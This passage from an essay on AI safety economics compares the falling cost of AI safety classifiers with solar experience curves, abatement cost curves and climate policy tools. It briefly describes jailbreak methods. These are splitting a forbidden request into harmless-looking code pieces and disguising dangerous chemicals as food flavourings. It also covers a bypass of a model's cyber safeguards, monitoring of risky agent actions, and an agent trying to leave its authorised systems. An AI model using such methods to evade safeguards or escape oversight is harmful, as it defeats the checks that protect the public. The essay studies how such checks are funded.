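The first two premises hold for Anthropic's classifiers, whose computing cost fell about 29-fold between two generations. They are harder to defend for the industry as a whole. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning, in which a model checks content against written rules, took up to 16% of total computation in some launches. That figure covers image and video products and more kinds of harm, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's. Still, the two cases show that one developer's safeguards can get cheaper while another developer chooses an expensive design.

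The solar record also covers only one component, the module, and was still useful. The classifier record could be useful in the same way, but a subsidy justified by it should pay only for classifiers.

### What developers can learn from use

A developer can use real traffic to measure how often a classifier flags harmless requests, which helps with setting the threshold. This takes little traffic. An estimate based on 100 false alarms has a margin of error (one standard deviation) of about 10%. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of requests, 200,000 requests will produce 100 false alarms. A service that handles 10 billion exchanges a year receives that many requests in about ten minutes. A service with a hundredth of the traffic would need less than a day.

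On an experience curve, each doubling of output cuts cost by the same fraction, but the gains from learning where to set a safeguard's thresholds run out early. More traffic still helps with rare cases, such as a toxicologist's questions, though someone has to decide which flagged requests were harmless.

Developers say they learn from using safeguards. Anthropic said that deploying new cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Opus 4.7 would help it prepare a broad release of more capable models, according to ITPro. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company told users that false alarms from its weapons classifiers had fallen tenfold since it first described them, and by half since May, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI adjusts its policies as it learns more about the risks in production.

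The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5's biology classifier. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic may have learned which rules to rewrite from five weeks of user complaints, but the work itself was research.

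Part of the 85% reduction also came from Anthropic undoing its own choice to block almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. A developer that starts with a stricter filter can report a larger improvement later. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous requests, but it didn't publish the rate of missed attacks before and after the change, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from better technique. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the same 85% for Fable 5.1, released in September, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions for some users. The two biology figures probably describe one improvement, because two separate 85% reductions would leave only about 2% of the original interventions.

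When customers use a model, its developers learn less about successful attacks than about false refusals, because a scientist whose question is blocked will complain, but a criminal who gets an answer won't. Solar manufacturers don't have this problem, because they can test every module before it leaves the factory. AI developers find successful attacks mainly by paying testers or searching their records, and both cost money. Customer feedback is therefore more likely to reduce false refusals than to improve protection.

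Keeping records also raises privacy concerns for customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic to these models. Axios reports that the company has since introduced safeguards for business users, which it says protect privacy as much as retaining no data would and still let it police misuse.

Developers can also reuse a separate classifier to guard several models. Probes are the cheapest safeguard to run but among the hardest to reuse, because developers have to retrain them for each model. Companies can share tools too. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes ROOST, a $27 million nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up to build shared safety software, so that smaller platforms don't have to start from scratch.

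OpenAI's open-weight safeguard models apply whatever written policy a company gives them, so the company doesn't have to collect examples and train a classifier. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform these models. This is some evidence that experience matters, since companies can get examples by running safeguards. However, tens of thousands is a small number for a large service, and a company could also pay people to write examples.

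### Sorting the classifier savings

We can divide Anthropic's classifier savings by cause, much as Kavlak and colleagues did for solar modules. The table starts with the previous generation of classifiers at a relative cost of 100 and gives each cause's share of the savings on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Relative cost | Share of the savings | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reads question and answer together | 100 → 150 | Raised the cost | Response to new attacks |
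| Newer small model and more efficient software | 150 → 50 | 29% | Mostly spillover from general AI progress |
| Cheap screening model added | 50 → 28 | 16% | Research |
| Probe replaces the screening model | 28 → 3.5 | 55% | Research |

Research accounts for about 71% of the savings under this division. Both research changes were one-off redesigns. Economies of scale don't appear because the figures leave out development costs.

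Learning by doing could account for at most the 29%, and only if all of it came from practice at running classifiers. The true share is probably much smaller, because anyone who used the newer small model would have saved money. Cunningham and colleagues also made little use of customer traffic. They set thresholds for most of their comparisons on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They trained the probe on about a quarter of their model-written examples, because adding more didn't improve it. They used a month of production traffic to measure how often the finished system raised an alarm.

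Using safeguards may still have caused some of the savings indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues say that the first system's overhead and refusal rate limited its use in a real product. Fixing these problems is worth more to a company with a larger service, so growing use gave Anthropic a reason to pay for the research, as a growing market did for solar firms. If use did lower costs this way, a subsidy for using safeguards would work partly by making research more profitable. Paying for the research directly might be cheaper, especially since the probe technique dates back to at least 2016.

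### How attackers raise the cost

An improved solar cell stays improved because sunlight doesn't change in response, but people who attack AI models change their methods when the safeguards change.

Anthropic's testers found two ways around its previous classifiers. They could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, such as functions in a computer program, and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings. To stop these attacks, Anthropic moved to the design that cost 50% more.

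In June 2026 a discovery by outsiders led Anthropic to adopt a safeguard with more false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on the model three days after its release. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. By the end of the month it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests in ordinary programming. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier may have added false alarms without preventing much harm.

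Suppose that each doubling of use teaches a developer enough to cut the cost of a given level of protection by 20%, and teaches attackers enough to raise it by a fraction g. After a doubling, the cost is multiplied by

0.8 × (1 + g)

At g = 12.5%, the cost falls by 10% per doubling. At 25% it stays the same, and above 25% protection becomes more expensive with use. A chart of the cost would show only the net effect, so the line could be flat even if both sides were learning rapidly.

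Wider deployment also gives attackers more targets. A model that answers questions in a chat window needs fewer protections than one that reads a company's email and runs its software, because each new connection is another place where attackers can hide instructions.

Some safeguards become unnecessary as attackers gain the same abilities from other tools. Anthropic has proposed a scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks by comparing them with the tools attackers already have. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have ranked as severe in December 2021 but would score zero now, because every scanner detects the flaw. Developers can therefore stop paying to restrict abilities that have become common, though by then they usually have newer ones to restrict.

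### Whether the fall would last

Ren and colleagues point out that as models grow, some safety problems go away while others get worse or appear for the first time. Another round of redesign might make safeguards for today's abilities almost free, but we could learn little from that about the cost of handling problems that are new or getting worse.

Fable 5 needed more protection than earlier models. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, partly by moving staff from other teams. It also blocked a wider range of probably harmless requests than in any previous launch. Both increases came when the computing cost of a classifier was far lower than two years earlier.

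*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* gives some reason for hope. It argues that alignment has kept improving past the point where people could reliably supervise models directly, which is where progress might have stopped. It also argues that one clever idea won't finish the job, and calls for methods that turn more computation into better behaviour, tested over many rounds of experiments. If researchers find such methods, safety would get cheaper as computing does, though its cost might rise before it falls, as safety tax functions suggest.

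### Cheaper computing and safety spending

Cheaper computing also makes it cheaper to build more dangerous models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled how developers would respond to a change in its price. Each developer buys computation at a price r and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. These produce

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

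Here p is the model's performance and s its safety. A and B measure how productive the developer's spending is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computation. The key number is θ, which sets how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, so a high θ means a large safety tax. The probability that a developer doesn't cause a disaster is s/(1 + s), and its chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. If there is a disaster, every developer loses.

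When developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β. We can see why by multiplying both kinds of spending by c. Performance rises by a factor of c^β, and safety changes by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the price of computing halves, and a developer buys twice as much computing for each purpose. It starts with s = 9, or a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 0.5, s rises by a factor of 2^0.25 to 10.7, and the chance improves to about 91.5%. If θ is 1.5, s falls by the same factor to 7.6, and the chance drops to about 88%, even though the developer uses twice as much computing for safety.

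This undermines the premise that developers will adopt enough safeguards if they are cheap. Developers in the model buy more safety when it is cheaper, but when θ is high they don't buy enough to make up for their more powerful systems. The result concerns the price of computing, which affects both safety and performance. A better classifier design instead raises A, the amount of safety from each unit of computation, without directly improving performance. Among the sources of the classifier savings, the cascade and the probe fit this description better than the newer small model does.

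Subsidies can also make disaster more likely. If one developer gets a discount on computing, its rivals may cut corners to keep up. A large enough discount makes disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can take more care. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, Jensen considers price changes alone an unpromising way to improve safety and thinks discounts for passing a safety audit would probably work better.

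Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at many combinations of values instead of proving them. Computation is the only input in their model. Each developer chooses only once, so nobody learns from experience. The size of θ in real AI development is unknown.

Even a cheap safeguard may go unused if someone else benefits. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that provides an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots. Accidents increase in proportion to tokens used, and safety training makes them less likely. Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because its fees don't capture all the value its safety work has for others. Tsoy studies everyday failures like bad legal advice. The incentive to prevent catastrophes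 is probably even weaker, because they mostly harm outsiders.

Even a classifier that costs nothing to run could drive customers away if it interrupts their work. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards, which interrupted their work.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

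The cause of the savings affects how fast society should adopt AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) contrasts a model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which people learn about AI's risks by adopting it, with its own, in which safety knowledge comes mainly from computation set aside for research. Learning through adoption generally favours adopting faster, but faster adoption doesn't add to knowledge that comes from dedicated research.

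One test would compare two developers with similar research but different amounts of use. Suppose one has screened 100 times as many tokens as the other, which is about 6.6 more doublings. With a learning rate of 20%, the larger developer's classifiers should cost about 23% as much per token as the smaller one's at the same quality. If use doesn't matter, the costs should be about equal. The gap is large enough to show up in rough data, but no two developers publish comparable costs. The comparison could also be distorted, because developers with more customers tend to do more research, and published methods would let the smaller developer catch up without experience of its own.

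A developer could run a cleaner test alone by training two classifiers, one with examples and rules drawn from customer traffic and one without, and comparing them on the same new attacks and harmless requests. Repeating this with a tenth and a hundredth of the traffic would show how quickly the benefit levels off as traffic grows. Rebuilding the 2025 classifier design on a 2026 small model would show how much of the improvement is spillover from better models and how much comes from the redesigns.

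Fable 5's suspension was an accidental and much weaker test. Anthropic trained the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique while the public had no access to the model, so it can't have learned to block the technique from ordinary use of Fable 5. The 85% cut in biology fallbacks came after about five weeks of renewed use. Customers' complaints may have helped, but five weeks of research could have produced the same result.

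## Ranking safety measures by cost

A developer deciding which safeguards to buy this year could estimate what each available one costs per unit of harm prevented and start with the cheapest. It doesn't need to know why safeguards get cheaper to do this. Climate economists call a chart of such a ranking a marginal abatement cost curve, where "abatement" means cutting emissions and "marginal cost" means the cost of cutting the next tonne.

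### How to read the curve

Each measure on the chart is a block whose height is the cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide and whose width is the number of tonnes the measure could avoid in a year. The blocks run from the cheapest on the left to the most expensive on the right. According to the World Bank's *What you need to know about abatement costs and decarbonisation* (2023), the reasoning is that a fixed budget cuts emissions most if it goes to the measures with the lowest costs.

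Suppose a country could cut its emissions by 2 million tonnes a year with insulation at −$20 a tonne, 5 million with wind farms at $25, and 4 million with carbon capture at $95. The cost of insulation is negative because it saves more on heating than it costs to install. To cut 6 million tonnes, the country would use all the insulation and four-fifths of the wind. The total cost is the area of those blocks on the cost curve, −$40 million plus $100 million, or $60 million a year.

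The consulting firm McKinsey made these charts famous in the late 2000s. *Pathways to a Low-Carbon Economy* (2009) contains the second version of its global curve, which covers technical measures costing less than €60 a tonne in 2030. According to an earlier McKinsey Quarterly article, the cheapest measures mostly improve energy efficiency. McKinsey also published curves for many countries, and the British government used such curves as a basis for its carbon prices.

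### Hidden costs and wide ranges

Economists are suspicious of the negative blocks because people don't usually pass up chances to save money. Gillingham and Stock (2018) point out in *The Cost of Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* that McKinsey's figures are engineering estimates, which typically ignore how people behave. For example, a household may turn up the heating once insulation makes it cheaper. Engineering models often predict that insulating homes will pay for itself, but in a randomised trial the work cost more than it saved, and each tonne avoided cost $350. The researchers who ran the trial mainly blamed flaws in the engineering models.

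Kesicki and Ekins (2012), in *Marginal abatement cost curves*, list further weaknesses, including the neglect of non-financial costs and a limited treatment of uncertainty. Safety training for AI models can also have non-financial costs. Sun and colleagues' training, for example, hardly changed a model's average benchmark score but made it refuse more harmless requests. A ranking based only on the training bill and the benchmark score would make the training look nearly free.

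Gillingham and Stock also compiled the costs of actual policies from more than 50 economic studies. The table gives some of them, in 2017 dollars per tonne.

| Policy | Cost per tonne avoided |
|---|---|
| Nudging households to use less energy | −$190 |
| Reforestation | $1 to $10 |
| Wind subsidies | $2 to $260 |
| Insulating homes | $350 |
| Subsidies for battery electric cars | $350 to $640 |
| Solar subsidies | $140 to $2,100 |

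The wide ranges come partly from differences between places, since a turbine avoids more emissions on a windy site. A chart that gives each measure one height hides this variation and makes the order look more certain than it is. The width of each bar, which shows how much emissions the measure avoids, also matters. Nudges are the cheapest measure in the table, but Gillingham and Stock expect them to avoid few emissions and expect some of the effect to wear off.

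### Two filters that catch the same attacks

Kesicki and Ekins also warn that curves built by assessing each measure separately ignore interactions and can count the same reduction twice. Suppose filter A blocks 90% of attacks on an AI model for $1 million a year, and filter B blocks 80% for $0.5 million. Alone, A costs about $11,000 per percentage point of attacks blocked, and B costs $6,250. A curve built this way would put B first and A second, and together they would appear to block 170% of all attacks.

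Once B is in place, only 20% of attacks are left for A to block. The cost of adding A, per additional attack blocked, depends on how much the filters overlap.

| Overlap between the filters | Blocked by both together | Points A adds | Cost per point added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches everything B misses | 100% | 20 | $50,000 |
| Their errors are independent | 98% | 18 | About $56,000 |
| A catches everything B catches | 90% | 10 | $100,000 |

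A therefore costs 4.5 to 9 times as much per point as it would alone. In the last case, a developer that wanted to block 90% of attacks made a mistake by buying B first, because A alone would have done it for $1 million and the two together cost $1.5 million.

Errors in testing can also change the order. If B blocked only 40% of real attacks, it would cost $12,500 per point, and A would be the cheaper filter.

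Measures can also help each other. Combining electric cars with clean electricity avoids more emissions than the sum of what each would avoid alone. In cement making, the benefit of alternative raw materials depends heavily on whether the plant also captures its carbon. *Constructing Carbon Abatement Cost Curves* (Glenk, 2025) therefore finds that a curve that allows for interactions need not rise steadily from left to right. Similarly, a filter that flags suspicious AI conversations is more useful if the developer also employs people to investigate them.

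### Measures that save money

Taylor (2012), in *The ranking of negative-cost emissions reduction measures*, found an error in the ranking itself. The curve orders measures by

M = c / g

where c is the cost per unit of energy saved and g is the emissions avoided per unit of energy saved. If c is positive, avoiding more emissions lowers M, as it should. If c is negative, avoiding more emissions moves M closer to zero, which makes the measure look worse.

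Taylor illustrates this with insulation for homes heated by gas or by electricity, assuming that both fuels cost the same. Insulation saves £15.41 per megawatt-hour in either home. It avoids 51.8 kilograms of carbon per megawatt-hour in the gas-heated home and 124.1 in the electric one, because British electricity was dirtier than gas at the time. The cost per tonne of carbon avoided is therefore −£297 for the gas-heated home and −£124 for the electric one. The curve ranks the gas-heated home first, although insulating the electric one saves the same money and more than twice the carbon.

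Taylor shows that no other formula solves the problem, because an investor might prefer the measure with more profit and an environmentalist the one with less carbon. Taylor instead uses Pareto ranking, in which one measure beats another only if it is better on one count and at least as good on the other. Measures that no other measure beats share first place. Removing them and repeating the comparison gives second place, and so on.

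The error would affect any safety measure with a negative alignment tax. Suppose two changes to a model's training each save $1 million a year in customer support, but one prevents 1% of accidental failures and the other prevents 10%. Their costs per percentage point of failures prevented are −$1 million and −$100,000, so the curve would rank the less useful change first. This wouldn't matter to a developer that can make both changes, but a developer that followed the ranking and could make only one would pick the wrong one.

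### Slow measures and falling costs

A ranking by cost also leaves out how long a measure takes to expand. *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures* (Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, 2013) compares two invented measures. "Cheap" costs $30 a tonne and can avoid up to 1.5 billion tonnes a year, while "deep" costs $60 a tonne and can avoid up to 3.5 billion. Each year, cheap can add 60 million tonnes to its yearly abatement, and deep can add 50 million.

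A planner has to cut emissions by 3.75 billion tonnes a year by 2050. The cheap measure can supply 1.5 billion tonnes of this if it starts in 2026. The deep measure, which is more expensive, has to supply the other 2.25 billion. That takes 45 years, so it has to start in 2006. The best plan therefore starts the deep measure 20 years before the cheap one. If the planner waits until 2021 to start the deep measure, it will supply only 1.5 billion tonnes by 2050, and the planner will miss the target.

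Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte's figures are only illustrative, but the same conflict could arise in AI safety. A developer can add another classifier in weeks, whereas reliable ways to inspect a model's inner workings may take many years to develop. If developers will need those methods in ten years, they can't wait until they have used every cheaper measure before starting work on them. *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011), a National Academies workshop summary, says McKinsey-type curves give the illusion that nothing limits how fast a measure can spread and that people exhaust each option before moving to the next.

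Costs can also change because of what people buy. *Proper use of the abatement cost to steer the transition*, by the French climate economics institute I4CE, notes that the curves of 2007 showed solar and wind power as expensive, which implied avoiding them. Gillingham and Stock call the cost of a project on its own its static cost, and the cost after counting its effects on later projects its dynamic cost. By one estimate, solar subsidies in Germany and Spain had a static cost of €500 to €1,300 a tonne, but early subsidies probably helped lower panel prices for everyone. Panel prices fell by two-thirds between 2010 and 2015, after subsidised demand had begun to grow.

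Grubb, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic determinants of optimal global climate policy*, put this into a formula for the yearly cost of abatement:

C = c · [q · a² + 2p · τ² · (a′)²]

Here a is the amount of abatement, a′ is its rate of change, and c sets the overall scale. The first term is the static cost, and the second is the cost of changing the system, which is larger if the system takes a long time τ to change. The share of costs that are temporary is p, and q is 1 − p. If p is 0, only the ordinary cost curve is left. If p is above 0, early spending lowers later costs, and the best initial effort can cost more per tonne than the climate damage a tonne causes.

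Dynamic costs can also be higher than static costs. Gillingham and Stock give the example of nuclear power, whose construction costs rose. They also say the static cost is good enough for sealing leaking gas pipes. Gas companies already know how to do this, and the work involves digging up roads, so it will probably cost about the same in a few years. Expert red-teaming of AI models may be similar.

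### Attempts to rank AI safety work

AI safety has no well-known equivalent of McKinsey's chart, but some organisations have estimated the benefits of safety spending. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published models of its programmes for attracting and training researchers. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, which are years of research weighted by factors such as the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance to safety. The same year, the research organisation Rethink Priorities released a calculator that compares AI safety projects with health and animal welfare charities by years of healthy life saved per $1,000. Users can enter their own assumptions about a project's chance of success.

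Both models rely heavily on judgement for their inputs. Research years measure the work put into safety, so a programme could rank first without making any AI system safer. Years of healthy life are closer to what people care about, but estimating them depends on forecasts of disasters that have not happened.

If every measure addresses the same risk, a wrong estimate of that risk doesn't change their ranking. If the true risk is a tenth of the estimate, each measure costs ten times as much per unit of risk removed as estimated, but the order stays the same. The order can change when measures address different risks. Suppose two projects cost $5 million each. The first removes a tenth of the risk of an engineered pandemic, and the second removes a twentieth of the risk of losing control of an AI system. A funder who puts these risks at 1% and 4% would credit the projects with removing 0.1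 and 0.2 percentage points and choose the second. A funder who puts them at 4% and 1% would credit them with removing 0.4 and 0.05 points and choose the first.

In Redwood Research's tradeoff model, the cost of a safety measure is lost usefulness, not money. The developer picks the measures that offer the most safety for each unit of usefulness lost. Safety might be the chance that the developer's own AI doesn't cause a catastrophe. Usefulness might be the developer's speed of progress compared with what it would be if it ignored that risk, so a measure could cost "a 20% slowdown". The model only defines these quantities, so someone still has to estimate them.

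Suppose a developer will accept a slowdown of up to 10%. Safety measure P causes a 2% slowdown and removes 4% of the risk, Q causes a 5% slowdown and removes 5%, and R causes an 8% slowdown and removes 12%. Per point of slowdown, P removes 2% of the risk, R removes 1.5% and Q removes 1%. The developer should choose P and R, which together reach the 10% limit and remove 16% of the risk if their effects are additive.

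Redwood Research expects this to describe developers who care about the same risks as the person ranking the measures. It could also describe a company whose employees negotiate for safety measures, if they can choose the measures up to a fixed total cost. It doesn't describe a company that mainly wants to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. If those people have heard only of Q, the company might adopt only Q, which removes 5% of the risk. Someone trying to influence that company should rank measures partly by how hard it would be to get the company to adopt them, which also depends on how easy the measures are to explain and verify.

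### Spending most on the riskiest actions

The cost of a safety measure depends on which actions the developer applies it to. Several independent checks by a stronger model can make an action cost 100 times as much, but using them for only 0.1% of actions adds about 10% to the total cost.

Whether this treatment is worth buying depends on how concentrated the risk is. If the riskiest 0.1% of actions carry 90% of the risk, and the treatment removes all of it, a 10% increase in cost buys 90 points of risk reduction. Treating all the other actions would buy only the remaining 10 points, at roughly 9,000 times the cost per point. On an abatement curve, the treatment would appear as a wide, low block for the riskiest actions and a narrow, extremely tall one for the rest.

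Identifying those actions is the weak point. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a selector catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The developer would then treat about 1.1% of all actions, and its total cost would more than double. To keep the extra cost at 10%, the developer would need a selector that flags only about one harmless action in 10,000. That selector would still miss a tenth of the dangerous actions, and attackers would try to make their actions look ordinary.

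A developer can avoid some of this by deciding in advance where dangerous actions can happen. Companies give a few people access to the bank account and make everyone else send requests through them, rather than trying to guess which employees might steal. An AI agent could similarly need approval from a more expensive, more closely checked system before deleting records or moving money. This works for actions that pass through a known approval step, but it doesn't help much with dangerous advice, which can appear in any conversation.

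### What a ranking could be used for

A cost ranking is most useful for choosing among measures that address the same danger at the same time. I4CE argues that comparing the cost per tonne of renovating buildings with that of forestry is pointless, because the climate targets require work in both. Similarly, a developer that needs protection against both biological and cyber misuse learns little from finding that protection against one costs less per blocked attack.

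The developer would also have to update the ranking after each purchase. Ten filters have 1,023 possible combinations, but the developer could test each filter alone, keep the best, test each of the other nine alongside it, and so on, which takes at most 55 tests. As in the example with two filters, this shortcut can still lead to a wasteful purchase, so the developer should check at the end whether it can drop anything it bought early.

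Taylor's method also works for safeguards with several kinds of cost. Cunningham and colleagues' tests of four Anthropic classifier systems, described earlier, measured each system's computing cost, refusal rate and rate of serious vulnerabilities. The two-stage cascade did at least as well on all three as the previous generation and the exchange classifier, so a developer could rule those two out without putting a price on each measure. The vulnerability rates are based on few discoveries, however. The production system cost less to run than the cascade and had fewer vulnerabilities per attempt, but it refused slightly more traffic.

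Choosing between those two requires putting a price on refusals. If the previous generation's overhead was 23.7%, the production system would save the invented chat service, which spends $100 million a year on computation, about $5.8 million a year. It would also refuse about 1.4 million more requests. Even if all those requests were harmless, and without counting its lower vulnerability rate, the production system would be the better choice unless each extra refusal cost users more than about $4.

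## What follows if safety has no cost metric

A funder can compare safeguards roughly, one purchase at a time, but a government that wants every AI developer to do more safety work has to set a general rule or payment. Several of the best-known rules and payments in climate policy depend on counting something, though other tools need less measurement. A feed-in tariff guarantees a solar or wind plant a fixed price for each kilowatt-hour, often for 20 years. A carbon price charges polluters for each tonne they emit. In an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to pay a set price for each unit of a product that may not exist yet, provided it meets a standard.

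| Policy tool | What someone has to measure | Needs a unit of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-in tariff | Output | Yes |
| Carbon price | Harm done | Yes |
| Advance purchase commitment | Units delivered that meet a standard | Yes |
| Tax credit | Spending on qualifying work | No |
| Research grant | Progress on an agreed plan | No |
| Required practice | Whether the company follows it | No |
| Audit | Whether the company's controls work as described | No |
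| Liability | The damage in one case, after it happens | No |
| Prize | Whether an entry reaches the goal | No, but it needs a clear test |

### Paying for a stand-in

A government without a unit of safety could pay for something related to it, such as benchmark points. But a measure becomes less reliable when there is a reward for raising it, a problem now known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original, narrower observation in the 1970s, when he noted that statistical patterns in the economy tended to break down once officials used them to control it.

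Suppose a developer can raise its score on a safety benchmark in two ways. Fixing the underlying fault costs $1 million per point. Training the model on questions that resemble the test costs $200,000 per point and makes nobody safer. If a government pays $500,000 per point, only the second method is profitable. When the developer switches to it, the cost per point falls by 80%, and a chart of that cost looks like an experience curve.

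An AI equivalent of a carbon price might charge developers for each serious vulnerability in their safeguards. At $1 million each, a company that paid testers to find one vulnerability would owe $1 million on top of the testers' wages, while a company that did no testing would owe nothing. Large American power plants have meters in their smokestacks, so a utility can't lower its emissions count by not looking. To prevent this with AI, a regulator would have to test the models itself.

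An advance purchase of red-teaming hours would encourage companies to supply cheap labor. If the government pays $100 an hour, a company can hire beginners for $30 and keep the difference. The beginners would probably find far fewer jailbreaks than experts, given how much skill mattered in FAR.AI's test.

Advance purchase has worked for vaccines. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. The Center for Global Development reports that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children by 2020 and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Regulators could test a vaccine before anyone paid for it, and each dose had much the same effect. Bacteria also adapt to vaccines far more slowly than people find new jailbreaks. An AI safety filter that met the standard in January might fail in March, while buyers were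 still paying for it under the contract.

Paying people by even a well-defined unit can create bad incentives. Under a United Nations scheme, refrigerant factories earned carbon credits for destroying a by-product that warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Some could earn more from the credits than from the refrigerant, so they had a reason to produce more of the by-product. Some of the tonnes they destroyed were produced only because of the credits.

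### Payments that assume a learning rate

A government that pays per unit also has to decide how quickly to lower the payment. Meissner and Burke warn that overly optimistic learning rates for carbon removal could distort subsidies. Governments may underpay early suppliers because they expect savings that don't happen, or overpay under a contract if costs fall faster than expected.

Suppose a government pays $100 for each unit of a safeguard. It expects output to double every year and assumes a learning rate of 20%, so it cuts the payment by 20% a year. After five years it pays $33. If the true learning rate is 1%, the overall rate for carbon removal, a unit still costs $95 and suppliers will stop selling. If the true rate is 40%, a unit costs $8 and the government is paying about four times the cost.

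Anthropic's classifier record doesn't show which rate to assume, because the company keeps its usage figures private. Germany largely stopped guessing the cost of big solar and wind plants in 2017, when it began setting their payments by auction. Bids show what suppliers expect a unit to cost, but suppliers can't bid until the unit is defined.

### What people have proposed

The main proposals for funding AI safety don't need a cost metric because they pay for work or for reaching a goal. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for research in eight areas, including alignment, privacy and protection against attacks. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public policy on managing risk. The credit would expire after ten years. Axios'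 *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group was asking Republicans to include it in that year's budget package.

The proposal doesn't specify whether the credit applies to all of a company's safety spending or only to increases in it. If only increases count, a company that spends $100 million every year gets nothing. One that alternates between $50 million and $150 million spends the same on average but gets $25 million every second year. The eight areas are also broad. "Human-AI collaboration" could cover much of the work of making a chatbot pleasant to use, so companies might relabel product research as safety research.

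*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes adding incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety programmes. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* proposes tax credits, along with an advantage in government purchasing for systems verified as safe. Neither approach needs a running total of how much safety has been produced, but both need an official to decide which products or developers qualify.

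Britain has already funded safety research through grants. AISI reports that the first round of its Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. It pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. The UK government also announced up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon's cloud business. Milestone reports can show that researchers did the work, but not that it made AI safer.

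Prizes pay only for success. The essay *AI safety prizes* argues that they suit problems where nobody can predict the winner and a valid solution is easy to verify. Finding backdoors in a model might qualify, because the organiser can plant them and check whether entrants find them. But a method that finds planted backdoors may miss those that arise some other way. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, a LessWrong post that supports paying for results, accepts that entrants will concentrate on whatever the funder specifies. A prize limits this problem because the organiser has to protect one test from gaming for a short time, rather than a unit of measurement for 20 years.

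*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024) proposes an EU programme that rewards developers as they reach successive safety milestones. Its administrators would have to measure safety well enough to recognise each milestone and decide how much to reward each one.

### Aviation and cybersecurity

Aviation has a good measure of safety. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, halving about every nine years. This measure leaves out what airlines and governments spent, so it isn't a cost curve.

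Airlines record every flight, and a crash is hard to hide. AI developers can count exchanges just as easily, but nobody has a full count of the harm those exchanges lead to. Crashes have also become too rare for airlines to learn much from them, so aviation collects reports of smaller mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report them. An AI regulator could copy this by counting near misses, such as an agent that tries to leave its authorised systems and fails.

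Cybersecurity has no equally good measure, and its specialists have argued for decades about how to calculate the return on security spending. The usual formula is

return = (s · L − c) / c

where L is the loss a company expects each year, s is the share of it that a measure prevents and c is the measure's yearly cost. Suppose a break-in would cost $5 million and the company expects one every ten years, so L is $500,000. A tool that costs $100,000 a year and prevents 60% of the loss returns 200%. If the company instead expects a break-in every 50 years, L is $100,000 and the return is −40%. Few companies know which estimate is right, because attackers change their methods and many victims keep quiet.

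Companies buy security anyway, partly because customers, insurers and card networks demand particular practices and audits, but a company can meet these demands and still be vulnerable. Target, an American retailer, passed an audit against the card industry's security rules in September 2013, and about two months later hackers began stealing card numbers from its shops. Laws that make companies disclose data thefts have probably done more to improve measurement, because they produce records that insurers and researchers can use.

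### Whether to build the metric first

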